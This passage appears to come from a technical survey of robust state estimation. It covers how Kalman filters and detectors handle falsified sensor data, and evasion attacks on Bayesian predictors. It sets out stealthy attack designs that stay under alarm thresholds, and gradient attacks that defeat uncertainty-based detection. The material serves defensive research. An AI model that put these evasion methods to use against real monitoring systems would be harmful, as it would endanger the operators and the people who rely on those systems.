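Here $d$ and $m$ are the dimensions of the state and the measurement, $C$ depends on the system, and the last term goes to zero as the record gets longer. The excess is roughly proportional to the corrupted share and hardly grows with the record, since $\log\log T$ is 1.9 for a thousand steps and 3.0 for a billion. Without corruption, the method with high probability gives the same answer as the ordinary Kalman smoother.

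In the cold store with a wandering temperature ($\sigma^2 = 0.1$, $\tau^2 = 1$), 1% corruption over 10,000 readings gives a main term of $0.056\,C$, while the oracle's score is about 0.99. The theorem does not give a value for $C$, so an analyst cannot turn the bound into an error in degrees.

The theorem has two conditions. The first, complete observability, means that some fixed number $s$ of consecutive clean measurements is enough to determine the state. Formally, the eigenvalues of

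$$\mathcal{O}_s=\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}(F^i)^{\top}H^{\top}H\,F^i$$

must lie between two positive multiples of $s$. The second, uniform stability, means that no power of $F$ stretches a vector by more than a fixed factor $\rho$. A random walk satisfies both conditions. A system whose state grows exponentially fails the second, and there even the oracle can lose track if the attacker controls too many measurements.

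Some of the excess is unavoidable. Suppose the state is a fresh draw of $d$ standard normal values at each step, the measurement noise also has variance 1, and the attacker sends values from the same distribution as genuine measurements. No test can distinguish the false measurements from the genuine ones, and the excess is at least about $d\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)/(2-\epsilon)$. With ten components and 10% corruption, this bound is 0.47, compared with an oracle score of 9.

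### How the algorithm looks for clean measurements

If the analyst knew every $z_t$, this would be an ordinary smoothing problem. The algorithm treats the $z_t$ as unknowns, along with the states and the noise, and minimises the score under constraints that the true values almost certainly satisfy. The states must follow the dynamics, the noise must have a plausible size, and about $1-\epsilon$ of the measurements must count as clean. In every window of consecutive steps, the rejected measurements must also contain no more than roughly a share $\epsilon$ of the information about the state. Corruption at random steps satisfies this last constraint because it reduces $\mathcal{O}_s$ evenly in all directions.

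Trying every pattern of zeros and ones would take $2^T$ attempts. The sum-of-squares relaxation avoids this by solving for the averages of products of up to four unknowns, as if the solution were drawn at random from a distribution over valid solutions. These averages must agree with the constraints, and the average of any squared expression must not be negative. The averages don't have to match any real distribution, which makes the problem convex. The proof of the error bound uses only inequalities that such averages satisfy, so the bound still holds when the algorithm uses each state's average as its estimate.

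In the proof, the clean measurements within a long enough window determine most directions of the state well, and any error in the remaining directions shrinks under the system's own dynamics. The squared error therefore at least halves from the start of one window to the start of the next, apart from an added noise term.

The relaxation's running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time), but the power is high. A stream of 100 scalar measurements has about 400 unknowns (a state, two noise terms and a clean-or-false indicator for each step), which form about 1.1 billion products of up to four unknowns. With 1,000 measurements, there are about ten trillion products. A Kalman filter needs only a few arithmetic operations per scalar measurement. The windows in the proof can also be very long, because their length grows with the twelfth power of $\rho$. The paper reports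 no experiments.

### Filtering as measurements arrive

Chen and colleagues turn their smoother into a two-stage filter. At each step, they run a simpler version of the smoother on the data to date, which gives a band that contains the clean measurements with high probability. They keep measurements inside the band and replace the others with the band's centre. An ordinary Kalman filter then processes the cleaned data. The Kalman filter's exponential forgetting keeps the remaining errors from building up, as in the work of Schick and Mitter.

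The resulting guarantee is weaker. For a fixed system and a long record, the average squared error in predicting the next state exceeds the oracle filter's by at most about

$$\text{constant}\times\epsilon\,(\log T)^{k}$$

for some fixed power $k$. Between a thousand steps and a billion, $\log T$ rises from 6.9 to 20.7. False measurements inside the band still get through, so a wider band gives the attacker more room. The filter must also solve the huge convex problem again at every step, each time on a longer record.

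A much simpler filter has a guarantee if the influence of past states steadily fades, as when a temperature always drifts back towards the same level. It calculates the usual estimate from only the most recent measurements and returns the long-run average whenever that estimate is implausibly large. Chen and colleagues prove that its mean squared distance from the filter on clean data is of order $\epsilon^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms, where $\epsilon$ is the corrupted share of measurements. Making this bound ten times smaller requires the corrupted share to be about a thousand times smaller. The guarantee weakens as the system gets closer to a random walk, which has no long-run level to return to.

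### What happens when the attacker chooses the time steps

A random walk of 10,000 unit steps typically ends about 100 units from where it started. A fixed limit on measurements must be at least that wide to avoid rejecting much genuine data, so an attacker can send false values of about 100 without exceeding it. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues can handle such values when the corrupted time steps are random, but no algorithm can if the attacker also chooses the steps.

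Suppose the attacker may corrupt any 100 of the 10,000 measurements ($\epsilon = 0.01$). The attacker simulates a second random walk over the last 200 steps, starting from the true state at the beginning of that stretch. At 100 of these steps, picked at random, the attacker replaces the genuine measurement with a noisy measurement of the simulated walk. The analyst then sees two interleaved walks with 100 measurements each, both behaving exactly as the model predicts, and cannot tell from the data which one is real.

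After $k$ steps, the squared distance between the two walks averages $2k$. Any estimate is at least half the distance between the walks away from one of them, so its expected squared error over the two equally likely cases is at least $k/2$. At the end of the stretch this bound is 100, which is a root mean squared error of 10, compared with 0.79 for a Kalman filter on clean data. Averaged over the whole stream, the squared error is at least about $\epsilon^2T$. This bound is 1 here and doubles if the stream is twice as long.

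In the cold store, the temperature changes more slowly. With one reading a minute, an attacker who can falsify 100 of a week's readings can force a typical error of at least 3.2 degrees by the end of a 200-minute attack, compared with about 0.5 degrees normally. If the falsified readings were chosen at random instead, the attacker would control only about two in a typical 200-minute stretch. But with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attacker would control about half the readings even under random selection, so the same attack would work. The theorem therefore requires $\epsilon < 0.5$.

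An attacker who chooses which steps to corrupt can also hide part of the state permanently. For example, if a sensor reads ten components in rotation, an attacker who falsifies every tenth reading controls only 10% of the data but leaves the analyst with no genuine reading of one component.

An analyst with several sensors can sometimes make the random-coin assumption true. If ten sensors measure the same quantity and the analyst reads one at random at each step, an attacker who has taken over two of them controls a random 20% of the measurements. Reading all ten and taking the median is safer, but it requires ten readings per step instead of one.

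### When the analyst must also learn the dynamics

All these results assume that the analyst knows $F$. The RobustLDS estimators of Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi learn $F$ from a single record of states. The analyst records the states directly, without measurement noise, but the attacker has falsified $s$ of them. Each false state spoils two transitions, one into it and one out of it.

Their first approach adapts least trimmed squares, a regression method that fits only the records that agree best. With $\tilde\theta_t$ for the recorded state, it solves

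$$\min_{F,\,z}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}z_t\,z_{t+1}\,\|\tilde\theta_{t+1}-F\tilde\theta_t\|^2,\qquad z_t\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t=T-s$$

so a transition counts only if both of its states do. The analyst must know $s$. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi try four relaxations that avoid searching every pattern. Each alternates between choosing the states to keep and refitting $F$, starting from an ordinary fit to the contaminated data. None has a proof that it reaches the right answer.

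The method with a proof is a group-sparse estimator. It discards transitions with very large values and gives each of the others its own correction $u_t$:

$$\min_{F,\,u}\;\frac12\sum_t\|\tilde\theta_{t+1}-F\tilde\theta_t-u_t\|^2+\lambda\sum_t\|u_t\|$$

The penalty sets most corrections to exactly zero. If $F$ is an $n \times n$ matrix with $k$ non-zero entries, the squared error of its estimate, summed over the entries, is of order

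$$\frac{k}{T}+\frac{n\,s}{T}$$

apart from logarithms. The first term vanishes as data accumulate, but the second does not if the attacker keeps control of a fixed share $s/T$. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi expect that a better analysis would replace $s/T$ with its square.

The theorem assumes that the attacker picks the time steps obliviously and that the influence of the system's past states fades over time. The analyst must also know the sum of the absolute entries of the true $F$. As stated, the theorem requires $T$ to exceed a multiple of $k^2s$, so with $k = 150$ non-zero entries it covers a corrupted share of less than one in 22,500. A remark in the paper gives a milder condition without the factor $s$, and Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi attribute the factor $k^2$ to their method of proof.

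The simulations used systems with 50 components and 150 non-zero entries, up to 800 steps and up to 10% corruption. Ordinary least squares did badly when heavy-tailed errors occurred at random steps. At 10% corruption, the best method was a relaxation that gives each transition its own weight, closely followed by a version of the group-sparse estimator that limits the number of corrections instead of penalising their size.

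The version with the proof did worse in some tests. When the attack reversed the signs of random states, this version made no corrections and gave the same answer as ordinary least squares. It corrects a transition only if the residual, the part that $F$ leaves unexplained, is longer than $\lambda$. For 50 components, 800 steps and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formula sets $\lambda$ at about 32, while a typical noise vector has a length of 7. An attacker can therefore cause residuals much longer than the noise without triggering a correction.

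Another test corrupted the largest states, which an oblivious attacker could not have picked out. The best methods still recovered $F$ well, but the attack only added random noise and did not push the estimate towards a particular wrong answer.

### Fast filters and proven filters

| Method | Attack covered by the theorem | What the theorem bounds | Work per measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted filter | One replaced measurement | Change in the posterior | About the same as a Kalman filter |
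| Filter bank of Schick and Mitter | Rare, isolated outliers from a known distribution | Approximation error as $\epsilon$ shrinks | Several Kalman filters and smoothers |
| Truncated filter of Chen and colleagues | Any values at random steps, if the state forgets its past | Distance from the filter on clean data | A weighted sum of recent measurements |
| Two-stage filter of Chen and colleagues | Any values at random steps, for any share below one half | Excess error over the oracle filter | A new convex problem with billions of terms |

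Fast filters that use a Huber loss or reduce the weight of large innovations lack comparable guarantees when a fixed share of measurements is hostile. Chen and colleagues explain that the usual proofs for robust regression rely on having many measurements of a fixed set of unknowns. In a stream, every new measurement adds a new unknown state, so those proofs do not apply.

An analyst could implement the two-stage design with less computation, for instance by running a Huber smoother over the last few hundred measurements and using its output to clean the filter's input. Unlike a filter working one step at a time, the smoother can use later measurements to reassess a suspicious one. But the theorem would no longer apply, because it requires a band that contains the clean measurements, and no one has proved that a Huber smoother provides one under attack.

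## Detecting manipulated measurements in a stream

Fast filters lack guarantees against a persistent attacker, so an analyst who relies on such a filter also needs an alarm. An early enough alarm lets the analyst switch to another sensor or stop acting on the estimate. Most alarms monitor the innovations, because the analyst knows how these should behave when the model is right and nobody tampers with the measurements.

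### The chi-squared alarm

Once a Kalman filter has settled, its innovations on clean data are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $S = H\Sigma_{t|t-1}H^{\top}+R$. The standard alarm squares each innovation and scales it by this covariance:

$$g_t = (y_t-\hat y_t)^{\top} S^{-1}(y_t-\hat y_t)$$

With $p$ sensors, $g_t$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of $p$ squared standard normal variables, so its average is $p$. The alarm sounds when $g_t$ exceeds a threshold $c$. It only alerts the analyst, whereas a gate discards the measurement.

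For two sensors, the probability that a clean reading exceeds the threshold $c$ is $e^{-c/2}$. Setting this to 1% gives $c = -2\log 0.01 = 9.21$. If the sensors report once a second, the analyst gets 36 false alarms an hour. To get one a day, the analyst has to raise the threshold to $2\log 86{,}400$, or 22.7.

The higher threshold delays detection. Suppose the two sensors' innovations are independent, and an attack shifts one sensor's innovations by a constant 2 standard deviations. Each reading then has a 20% chance of exceeding 9.21, so the alarm sounds after about 5 seconds on average. With the threshold at 22.7, the chance falls to 0.45% and the average delay rises to about 220 seconds.

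### Adding up evidence over time

The single-step test ignores evidence from earlier readings, whereas a windowed test adds up the last $\ell$ values of $g_t$. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows that on clean data this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $p\ell$ degrees of freedom, which gives the threshold directly. For two sensors and a window of ten, a threshold of 58.6 gives a false-alarm probability of one in 86,400 per reading. The same attack raises the average sum from 20 to 60 once it has affected all ten readings in the window, so the test has a better than even chance of raising an alarm by the tenth attacked reading.

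A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It adds each new $g_t$, subtracts an allowance $b$, and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + g_t - b)$$

The alarm sounds when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold, and the total then restarts from zero. The allowance must exceed $p$, or the total drifts upwards on clean data. An allowance close to $p$ makes the test sensitive to weak attacks but requires a higher threshold, which slows the response to strong ones. The threshold has no exact formula, so *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) calculates it by approximating the total with a Markov chain.

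They compare the tests by how much damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm. The table uses a version of the cold store with one sensor, where the temperature returns a tenth of the way to its normal level at each step. The state noise has variance 0.1 and the measurement noise has variance 1. For each test, the table shows the largest steady innovation that never raises an alarm and the lasting error it causes in the estimate. The false-alarm rate is 1% for the first three tests.

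| Test | Steady innovation, in standard deviations | Lasting error, in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 2.58 | 5.6 |
| Window of 10 | 1.52 | 3.3 |
| Window of 100 | 1.17 | 2.5 |
| Cumulative, with an allowance of 1.1 | 1.05 | 2.3 |

These figures come from dividing the window's threshold equally among its readings, so the square of the steady innovation is the threshold divided by $\ell$. Tunga and colleagues' formula for this attack gives an innovation smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{\ell}$. It does not satisfy their own condition that the sum reach the threshold, and it makes the windowed test look better than it is.

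A test with a longer memory limits lasting errors but permits larger single jumps. With one sensor, the window of ten lets through an innovation of up to 4.8 standard deviations if the other nine are close to zero. An analyst can cover both cases by running a single-step test alongside a cumulative one, but this causes more false alarms.

### Why false data can pass

The attacker described earlier, whose reports are always 1 degree above the filter's prediction, would not set off any of these alarms. In the cold store with a wandering temperature, the innovation variance is 1.37, so every false reading gives $g_t = 0.73$, which is below the clean average of 1. The attack is detectable from the signs of the innovations, which squaring discards. A running total of the signed innovations would catch it, because twenty innovations of +1 sum to 20, while the sum of twenty clean ones has a standard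 deviation of 5.2.

Other false data are undetectable by any test that uses only the innovations. Chattopadhyay and Mitra (2018), in *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems*, describe an earlier single-sensor result in which some manipulations leave the innovations independent, with the same zero mean and covariance. Any quantity computed from them then has the same distribution as on clean data, so the alarm sounds exactly as often as it would without an attack. The estimate can still be far from the true state, because the innovations do not measure that error when the reports are false.

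An attack can also go unnoticed if it triggers alarms only as often as the analyst expects false ones. If the analyst expects 36 false alarms an hour, an attack that causes 36 an hour looks normal. Tunga and colleagues note that such attacks can produce arbitrarily large errors unless the analyst adds other checks, because the number of alarms does not show how far each reading exceeded the threshold.

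### How much damage an undetected attack can do

In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) derive a bound that holds whichever test the defender uses. Their attacker falsifies the commands sent to the equipment but does not tamper with the sensors. They call an attack $\epsilon$-stealthy if no test that reliably detects it can have a false-alarm probability that falls faster than about $e^{-\epsilon k}$ with the number of measurements $k$. Here $\epsilon$ measures detectability, not the corrupted share. An $\epsilon$-stealthy attack must keep the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the attacked and clean measurements to at most $\epsilon$ per step in the long run.

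Let $\delta \ge 1$ be the larger solution of

$$\delta = 1 + \frac{2\epsilon}{p} + \log\delta$$

The attack can then raise the average squared error of the predicted measurement, scaled by the innovation covariance, by at most $p(\delta-1)$. An attack with $\epsilon = 0$ does no damage. For one sensor and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.21. In the cold store with a wandering temperature, an attack at that limit would raise the typical forecast error from 0.61 to 0.81 degrees, and the best test would need about 460 readings to reduce its false-alarm probability to 1%.

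For small $\epsilon$ the extra error is about $2\sqrt{\epsilon p}$, so making the attack a hundred times harder to detect reduces the extra error only tenfold. Bai and colleagues prove that an attacker can reach the limit exactly if the controls can produce any desired pattern in the measurements. The attacker must know the system's equations and the intended commands, but does not benefit from also knowing the true state.

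This bound does not apply to falsified sensors. When only the commands are false, the measurements still come from the true state, so a larger estimation error always produces larger innovations. When the measurements are false, the error can grow without larger innovations, so an attack on a sensor can be both harmful and undetectable.

The damage from a sensor attack depends heavily on the system's dynamics. The limits in the table exist because the temperature returns to its normal level. If it wanders freely, an attacker who stays just under the single-step threshold can move the estimate by 0.81 degrees per reading, or nearly 50 degrees in sixty readings. More generally, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2016) state in *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* that the error can grow without limit while the innovations stay nearly normal if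 the system has an unstable component along which false data can push the estimate. They cite demonstrations on unmanned ground and aerial vehicles in which false data, such as counterfeit GPS signals, pulled the estimated course away from the real one before anyone detected the attack.

### Protected and cross-checked sensors

The innovations from a sensor that the attacker cannot reach still reflect the error in the estimate. If false data have moved the estimate 5 degrees away from the true temperature, a protected thermometer with a noise of 1 degree will read about 5 degrees away from the prediction. The analyst can run one filter on the protected sensors and another on the rest, and sound an alarm when their estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

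This works only if the protected sensors measure enough of the state, and if the analyst guards their surroundings as well as their data.

Chattopadhyay and Mitra propose a detector that needs no protected sensor. It assumes that the attacker controls at most $n_0$ sensors at a time. For every way of splitting the sensors into a group of $n_0$ and the rest, it compares the estimates from the two groups. With ten sensors and $n_0 = 3$, there are 120 splits. In simulations with a low false-alarm rate, its detection probability was up to 75% higher than that of an earlier method that did use protected sensors. An attacker who controls every sensor can evade this detector by keeping all the estimates consistent.

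### Detecting the change as quickly as possible

If the analyst can describe how measurements would look under attack, a likelihood ratio uses them better than a squared innovation does. In *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack*, Gupta, Sikdar and Chattopadhyay (2020) look for the detection rule with the shortest average delay for a given false-alarm probability.

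Their Bayesian version assumes that an attack which has not yet begun starts at the next step with known probability $\theta$. Let $\beta_t$ be the odds that an attack is under way, and $\Lambda_t$ the likelihood of the latest innovation under attack divided by its likelihood without one. Bayes' rule gives

$$\beta_t = \Lambda_t\,\frac{\beta_{t-1}+\theta}{1-\theta}$$

Suppose an attack that hasn't yet started has a one-in-a-thousand chance, $\theta$, of starting at each reading, and each value observed is five times as likely under attack as under normal operation. Over six readings, the probability that an attack has started rises from 0.5% after the first to 2.9%, 13%, 44%, 80% and 95%. The best policy is to raise the alarm when this probability crosses a threshold.

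The calculation is harder in practice because the innovations after an attack depend on when it began. The analyst has to run a separate Kalman filter for every possible starting time, and the ideal threshold changes with the whole history. Gupta and colleagues therefore use a constant threshold, which they tune on simulated attacks.

Without a prior on the attack's starting time, the analyst can add up the log-likelihood ratios from each possible start to the present and raise an alarm when the largest total exceeds a threshold $h$. The average time between false alarms is at least $e^h$ readings, and the detection delay is about $h/I$ readings, where $I$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per reading under attack. At one reading a second, a target of one false alarm a day gives $h = 11.4$. A shift of 2 standard deviations gives $I = 2$, so the delay is about 6 seconds, compared with 220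 for the single-step test.

That speed depends on knowing the form of the attack. In simulations with one protected and one exposed sensor, the Bayesian rule was faster than three other detectors, but it was the only one given the attacker's transformation of the innovations. A detector that compared separate filters for the two sensors was nearly as fast without that information. Gupta and colleagues extend their rule to a finite list of possible attacks, though it becomes more demanding as the list grows. They leave unknown strategies as an open problem.

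### Tuning the filter to expose a bias

A Kalman filter's estimate follows a biased sensor, so most of the bias soon disappears from the filter's innovations. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, run a second estimator for detection and choose its gain to keep the bias visible. They measure visibility by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the attacked and clean innovations, which for normal noise is half the squared shift in their mean divided by the variance. The gain maximises this divergence for the bias that is hardest to detect among those that do a given amount of damage.

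They prove that the Kalman filter is the best choice at the moment the attack begins, because it has the smallest innovation variance. It is not generally the best later on. In the cold store whose temperature returns to normal, let $L$ be the gain with which an innovation enters the next forecast. The share of a constant bias that remains in the innovations is

$$\frac{1}{1+L/0.1}$$

The Kalman filter has a gain of $L = 0.19$ and leaves 34% of the bias in the innovation. A second estimator with a gain of 0.05 leaves 67% and raises the innovation variance only from 1.27 to 1.37, so the divergence is 3.6 times as large. The second estimator follows the temperature less accurately, so the analyst should use it only for the alarm.

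Dong and Teixeira tested the method on a simulated building with six rooms and five sensors. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the average delay was 25 readings for the estimator tuned for lasting biases and 44 for the Kalman filter. But the tuned estimator was more sensitive to errors in the model. When they changed the simulated system's equations by 20%, its false-alarm rate rose to 8%, compared with 4% for the Kalman filter.

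The design for lasting biases does not apply when the temperature wanders freely, because the bias eventually vanishes from the innovations at any positive gain. The total evidence is therefore limited, however long the analyst waits. For a sudden bias of 2 degrees, the divergence summed over all future readings is only 3.1. With a 1% chance of a false alarm, even a test designed for the exact size and starting time of the bias would detect it only 57% of the time. If the same bias builds up evenly over 100 readings, the detection rate falls to about 4%. Changing the gain does not help, since all these estimators process the same measurements.

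### Coding the sensor outputs

Miao and colleagues make false data visible by changing what the sensors transmit. The sensors multiply their vector of readings $y_t$ by a secret invertible matrix $M$, and the receiver multiplies by $M^{-1}$ to recover it. If an attacker on the network adds $a_t$ to the coded message, the receiver obtains

$$M^{-1}(M y_t + a_t) = y_t + M^{-1}a_t$$

To get past an ordinary alarm, an attack has to push the readings in a particular direction, and decoding changes that direction. Suppose the readings from two sensors are coded with a 30-degree rotation, and the attacker adds 10 to the first coded reading. After decoding, the first reading is 8.7 too high and the second is 5 too low. This error differs from the one the attacker intended by a vector of length 5.2, which can show up in the innovations.

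Coding adds no bits to the messages and does not affect accuracy when there is no attack. Miao and colleagues prove that the innovations grow without limit if the attacker designed an ever-growing error for the uncoded system and the matrix turns every direction the attack could use. The proof does not guarantee detection of a small, bounded error. The method also requires at least two sensors and assumes that the readings are genuine before coding, so it does not help if an attacker heats a thermometer to change its reading.

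The matrix has to stay secret, but an attacker who records enough traffic can estimate it. Without noise, the attacker needs roughly as many recordings as there are state components or sensors, whichever is larger. Noise makes an exact estimate difficult, but the sensors and receiver should still switch to a new matrix regularly, which they can do using synchronised random number generators. Miao and colleagues support the scheme with proofs and numerical examples.

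### Adding a known signal to the controls

An analyst who also controls the system can add a small random signal to the commands and check whether the measurements respond to it. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains this method, called dynamic watermarking, for a system with one state. The command is the intended input plus a private random value $e_t$. If the next measurement is genuine, it contains the effect of $e_t$. The method works well against a replay attack, in which the attacker records genuine measurements and sends them again later, because the recordings contain the effects of earlier random values.

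Suppose the cold store's controller reads the temperature without noise, and the temperature changes at random with a variance of 0.1 per step. The signal adds changes with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees. After the controller subtracts the expected effect of its commands, the residual variance should be 0.1. Replayed data contain the old signal and lack the new one, so the variance rises to 0.28. At one reading a second, a cumulative likelihood-ratio test set to give one false alarm a day would take about 30 seconds to detect the replay. With a signal half as strong, it would take nearly 5 minutes.

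The stronger signal almost doubles the variance of the step-to-step changes in temperature. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) treats the choice of signal as maximising the detection probability while limiting the loss of control performance. *DynaMark* (2025), a method for machine-tool controllers, varies the signal's strength over time based on the system's state and how well detection is working.

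Watermarks are much less useful against an attacker who adds an error to genuine measurements. The altered measurements still contain the response to the secret signal, and Miao and colleagues prove that no added control signal makes such an attack easier to detect with the chi-squared test. Coding addresses this attack if the attacker doesn't know the coding matrix, so it complements watermarking.

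*Time Constant* (2024) describes an experiment with a watermark on physical equipment at SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. The watermark consisted of small shifts in the timing of commands. The experimenters compared the distributions of a motorised valve's response times with and without the watermark. Some processes tolerate delayed valve commands better than others, so the analyst would need to find out how much delay is acceptable before using this method.

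## Whether Bayesian predictors resist altered inputs unaided

Evasion attacks alter only the input to a fitted model, whereas attacks on streams corrupt the data that update the estimate. Some researchers have hoped that a Bayesian model needs no extra defence against evasion. Its prediction averages over many plausible parameter values, so a change that produces a wrong prediction under some of them might not make the average wrong. If the altered input looks unlike the training data, the prediction should also be uncertain, which would warn the analyst.

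### The case for averaging

Most of this work concerns Bayesian neural networks, which have a posterior distribution over their weights instead of one fitted set. To make a prediction, the analyst draws many sets of weights and averages the outputs. An attacker who wants a wrong prediction usually follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the direction in which a small change increases the error fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step,

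$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the largest change allowed to any component of the input, such as one pixel. Projected gradient descent is stronger. It takes many smaller steps and moves the input back inside the allowed range whenever it leaves.

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that these gradients can cancel when averaged over the posterior. Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, since most combinations of pixel values don't form a recognizable image. A network that fits perfectly has zero loss throughout that part, so the loss can rise only in directions that lead out of it. For any slope in those directions, one infinitely wide network fits the training data perfectly with that slope, and another fits equally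 well with the opposite slope. If the posterior gives both the same weight, the average has no slope for an attacker to follow.

Suppose, for example, that a linear model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ was zero in every training record. The data contain no information about $w_2$, so its posterior equals its prior, say $N(0,1)$. An attacker who sets $x_2$ to 3 changes the prediction of a typical posterior draw by about 3 but does not change the average over draws. The predictive variance rises by 9, so the analyst can also see that something is wrong.

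The proof requires infinitely wide networks, independent normal priors on the weights, data in a linear subspace, and an average over the true posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately for data on curved surfaces too, and say that the protection from a variational approximation depends on its quality. The result describes the slope at the original input, which may not predict the effect of a large change. It also does not cover changes within the subspace. In the linear example, changing $x_1$ still changes the average prediction.

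Early experiments seemed to support the idea that Bayesian predictors resist altered inputs on their own. *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods* (2020) reported "excellent robustness" for networks sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo, but only a marginal gain for an approximation that needs less computation. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Bortolussi, Carbone and their co-workers reported 97% accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks.

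### What happened when others repeated the experiments

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind these claims and found that the attacks were too weak. The code averaged the gradients of the separate networks, but taking the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction gives a stronger attack. Very large network outputs caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero. The code also applied the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, twice. The second softmax reduces a probability of 100% for one of ten digits to 23%, which flattens the loss that the attack tries to increase.

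After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks was 2% for networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a precise but computationally intensive form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Accuracy for a variational approximation was 0.07%, compared with a reported 94%. Feng and colleagues accept the theorem but conclude that the experiments do not support it.

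They then ran their own tests on three tasks. In label prediction, the network classifies altered images. In adversarial example detection, the analyst rejects altered images using the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. In semantic shift detection, the analyst uses the same measure to reject images of a kind the network was never trained on, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. The attacker knew the whole model and used ten posterior draws at each step.

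In both detection tasks, half the test images were ordinary and half were altered or foreign. The analyst rejects the most uncertain images first, and the score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network gets every ordinary image right and every altered or foreign image wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the ordinary images first scores 12.5%. The table gives results for digits, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

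| Inference method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Detection of altered digits | Detection of altered clothing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 60% | 47% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 27% | 20% |
| Variational, over weights | 99.2% | 0.6% | 20% | 18% |
| Variational, over functions | 99.3% | 0.6% | 18% | 15% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | – | – |

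The Bayesian networks were no more accurate under attack than the ordinary one, and Feng and colleagues found no significant difference for smaller changes either. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, the accuracy of the three approximate methods fell from about 94% to about 5%.

Averaging over posterior draws removes the slopes on which the draws disagree but keeps those they share, and small shared slopes add up across pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each pixel has an average slope of 0.01 on the log-odds of the correct label, changing every pixel by 0.3 in the harmful direction lowers the log-odds by 2.4, which reduces a probability of 90% to 46%. Random changes of the same size would typically move the probability by less than one percentage point.

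The networks' uncertainty was little help in detecting attacks. Even an attack aimed only at accuracy defeated most of the detectors, because it drove the networks towards confident mistakes. The detection figures for altered digits come from a stronger attack, PGD+, which takes 40 steps to make the label wrong and another 40 to lower the uncertainty. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept some ability to detect altered digits, but its score fell to 41%, worse than random rejection, when the network classified clothing. More accurate inference therefore made the uncertainty harder to manipulate but did not make the labels more reliable. That network had only about 100,000 weights. Larger ones take too much computation to sample, so it is unknown whether they would behave differently.

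Feng and colleagues also rechecked a 2018 study in which Smith and Gal reported that a network's uncertainty could be used to detect altered photographs of cats and dogs. With several coding errors fixed, detection was no better than chance.

### Steering a prediction to a chosen value

Feng and colleagues attacked classifiers, where the attacker mostly wants a wrong label. In regression, an attacker may want a particular number. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua let the attacker pick any quantity $g(x,y)$ that depends on the input and the predicted outcome, together with a target $G^*$ for its average. The attacker then solves

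$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\;\big(\mu(x')-G^*\big)^2,\qquad \mu(x')=\mathbb{E}\big[g(x',y)\big]$$

where the average is over the posterior predictive distribution and $\epsilon$ limits the total length of the change. The gradient of the objective is $2(\mu-G^*)\nabla\mu$, with

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mu(x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{x'}\,g(x',y) + g(x',y)\,\nabla_{x'}\log p(y \mid x',\theta)\big]$$

Both factors are averages over draws of $\theta$ and $y$, so the attacker needs only samples from the fitted model, as in the poisoning attacks. Using separate samples for the two factors keeps the estimate unbiased.

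A second attack targets the whole posterior predictive distribution by minimising its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a distribution the attacker chooses. The gradient of this divergence contains a ratio of two posterior averages, and plain sampling gives a biased estimate of that ratio. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates from samples of different sizes.

Both attacks were tested on Bayesian linear regressions. The first was designed to move the predicted mean to twice the average response in the training data. The second was also designed to quadruple the predictive variance, starting from twice the original predicted mean. The table shows how far the predictions remained from these targets, so smaller numbers mean a more successful attack.

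| Data | Error in mean, no attack | $\epsilon = 0.2$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ | Divergence, no attack | $\epsilon = 0.2$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Building energy | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| House prices | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

House price predictions were the easiest to manipulate. In the wine data, an analyst could catch the larger attack with a simple range check, because it pushed predictions towards a score of about 12, whereas the actual scores run from 3 to 8.

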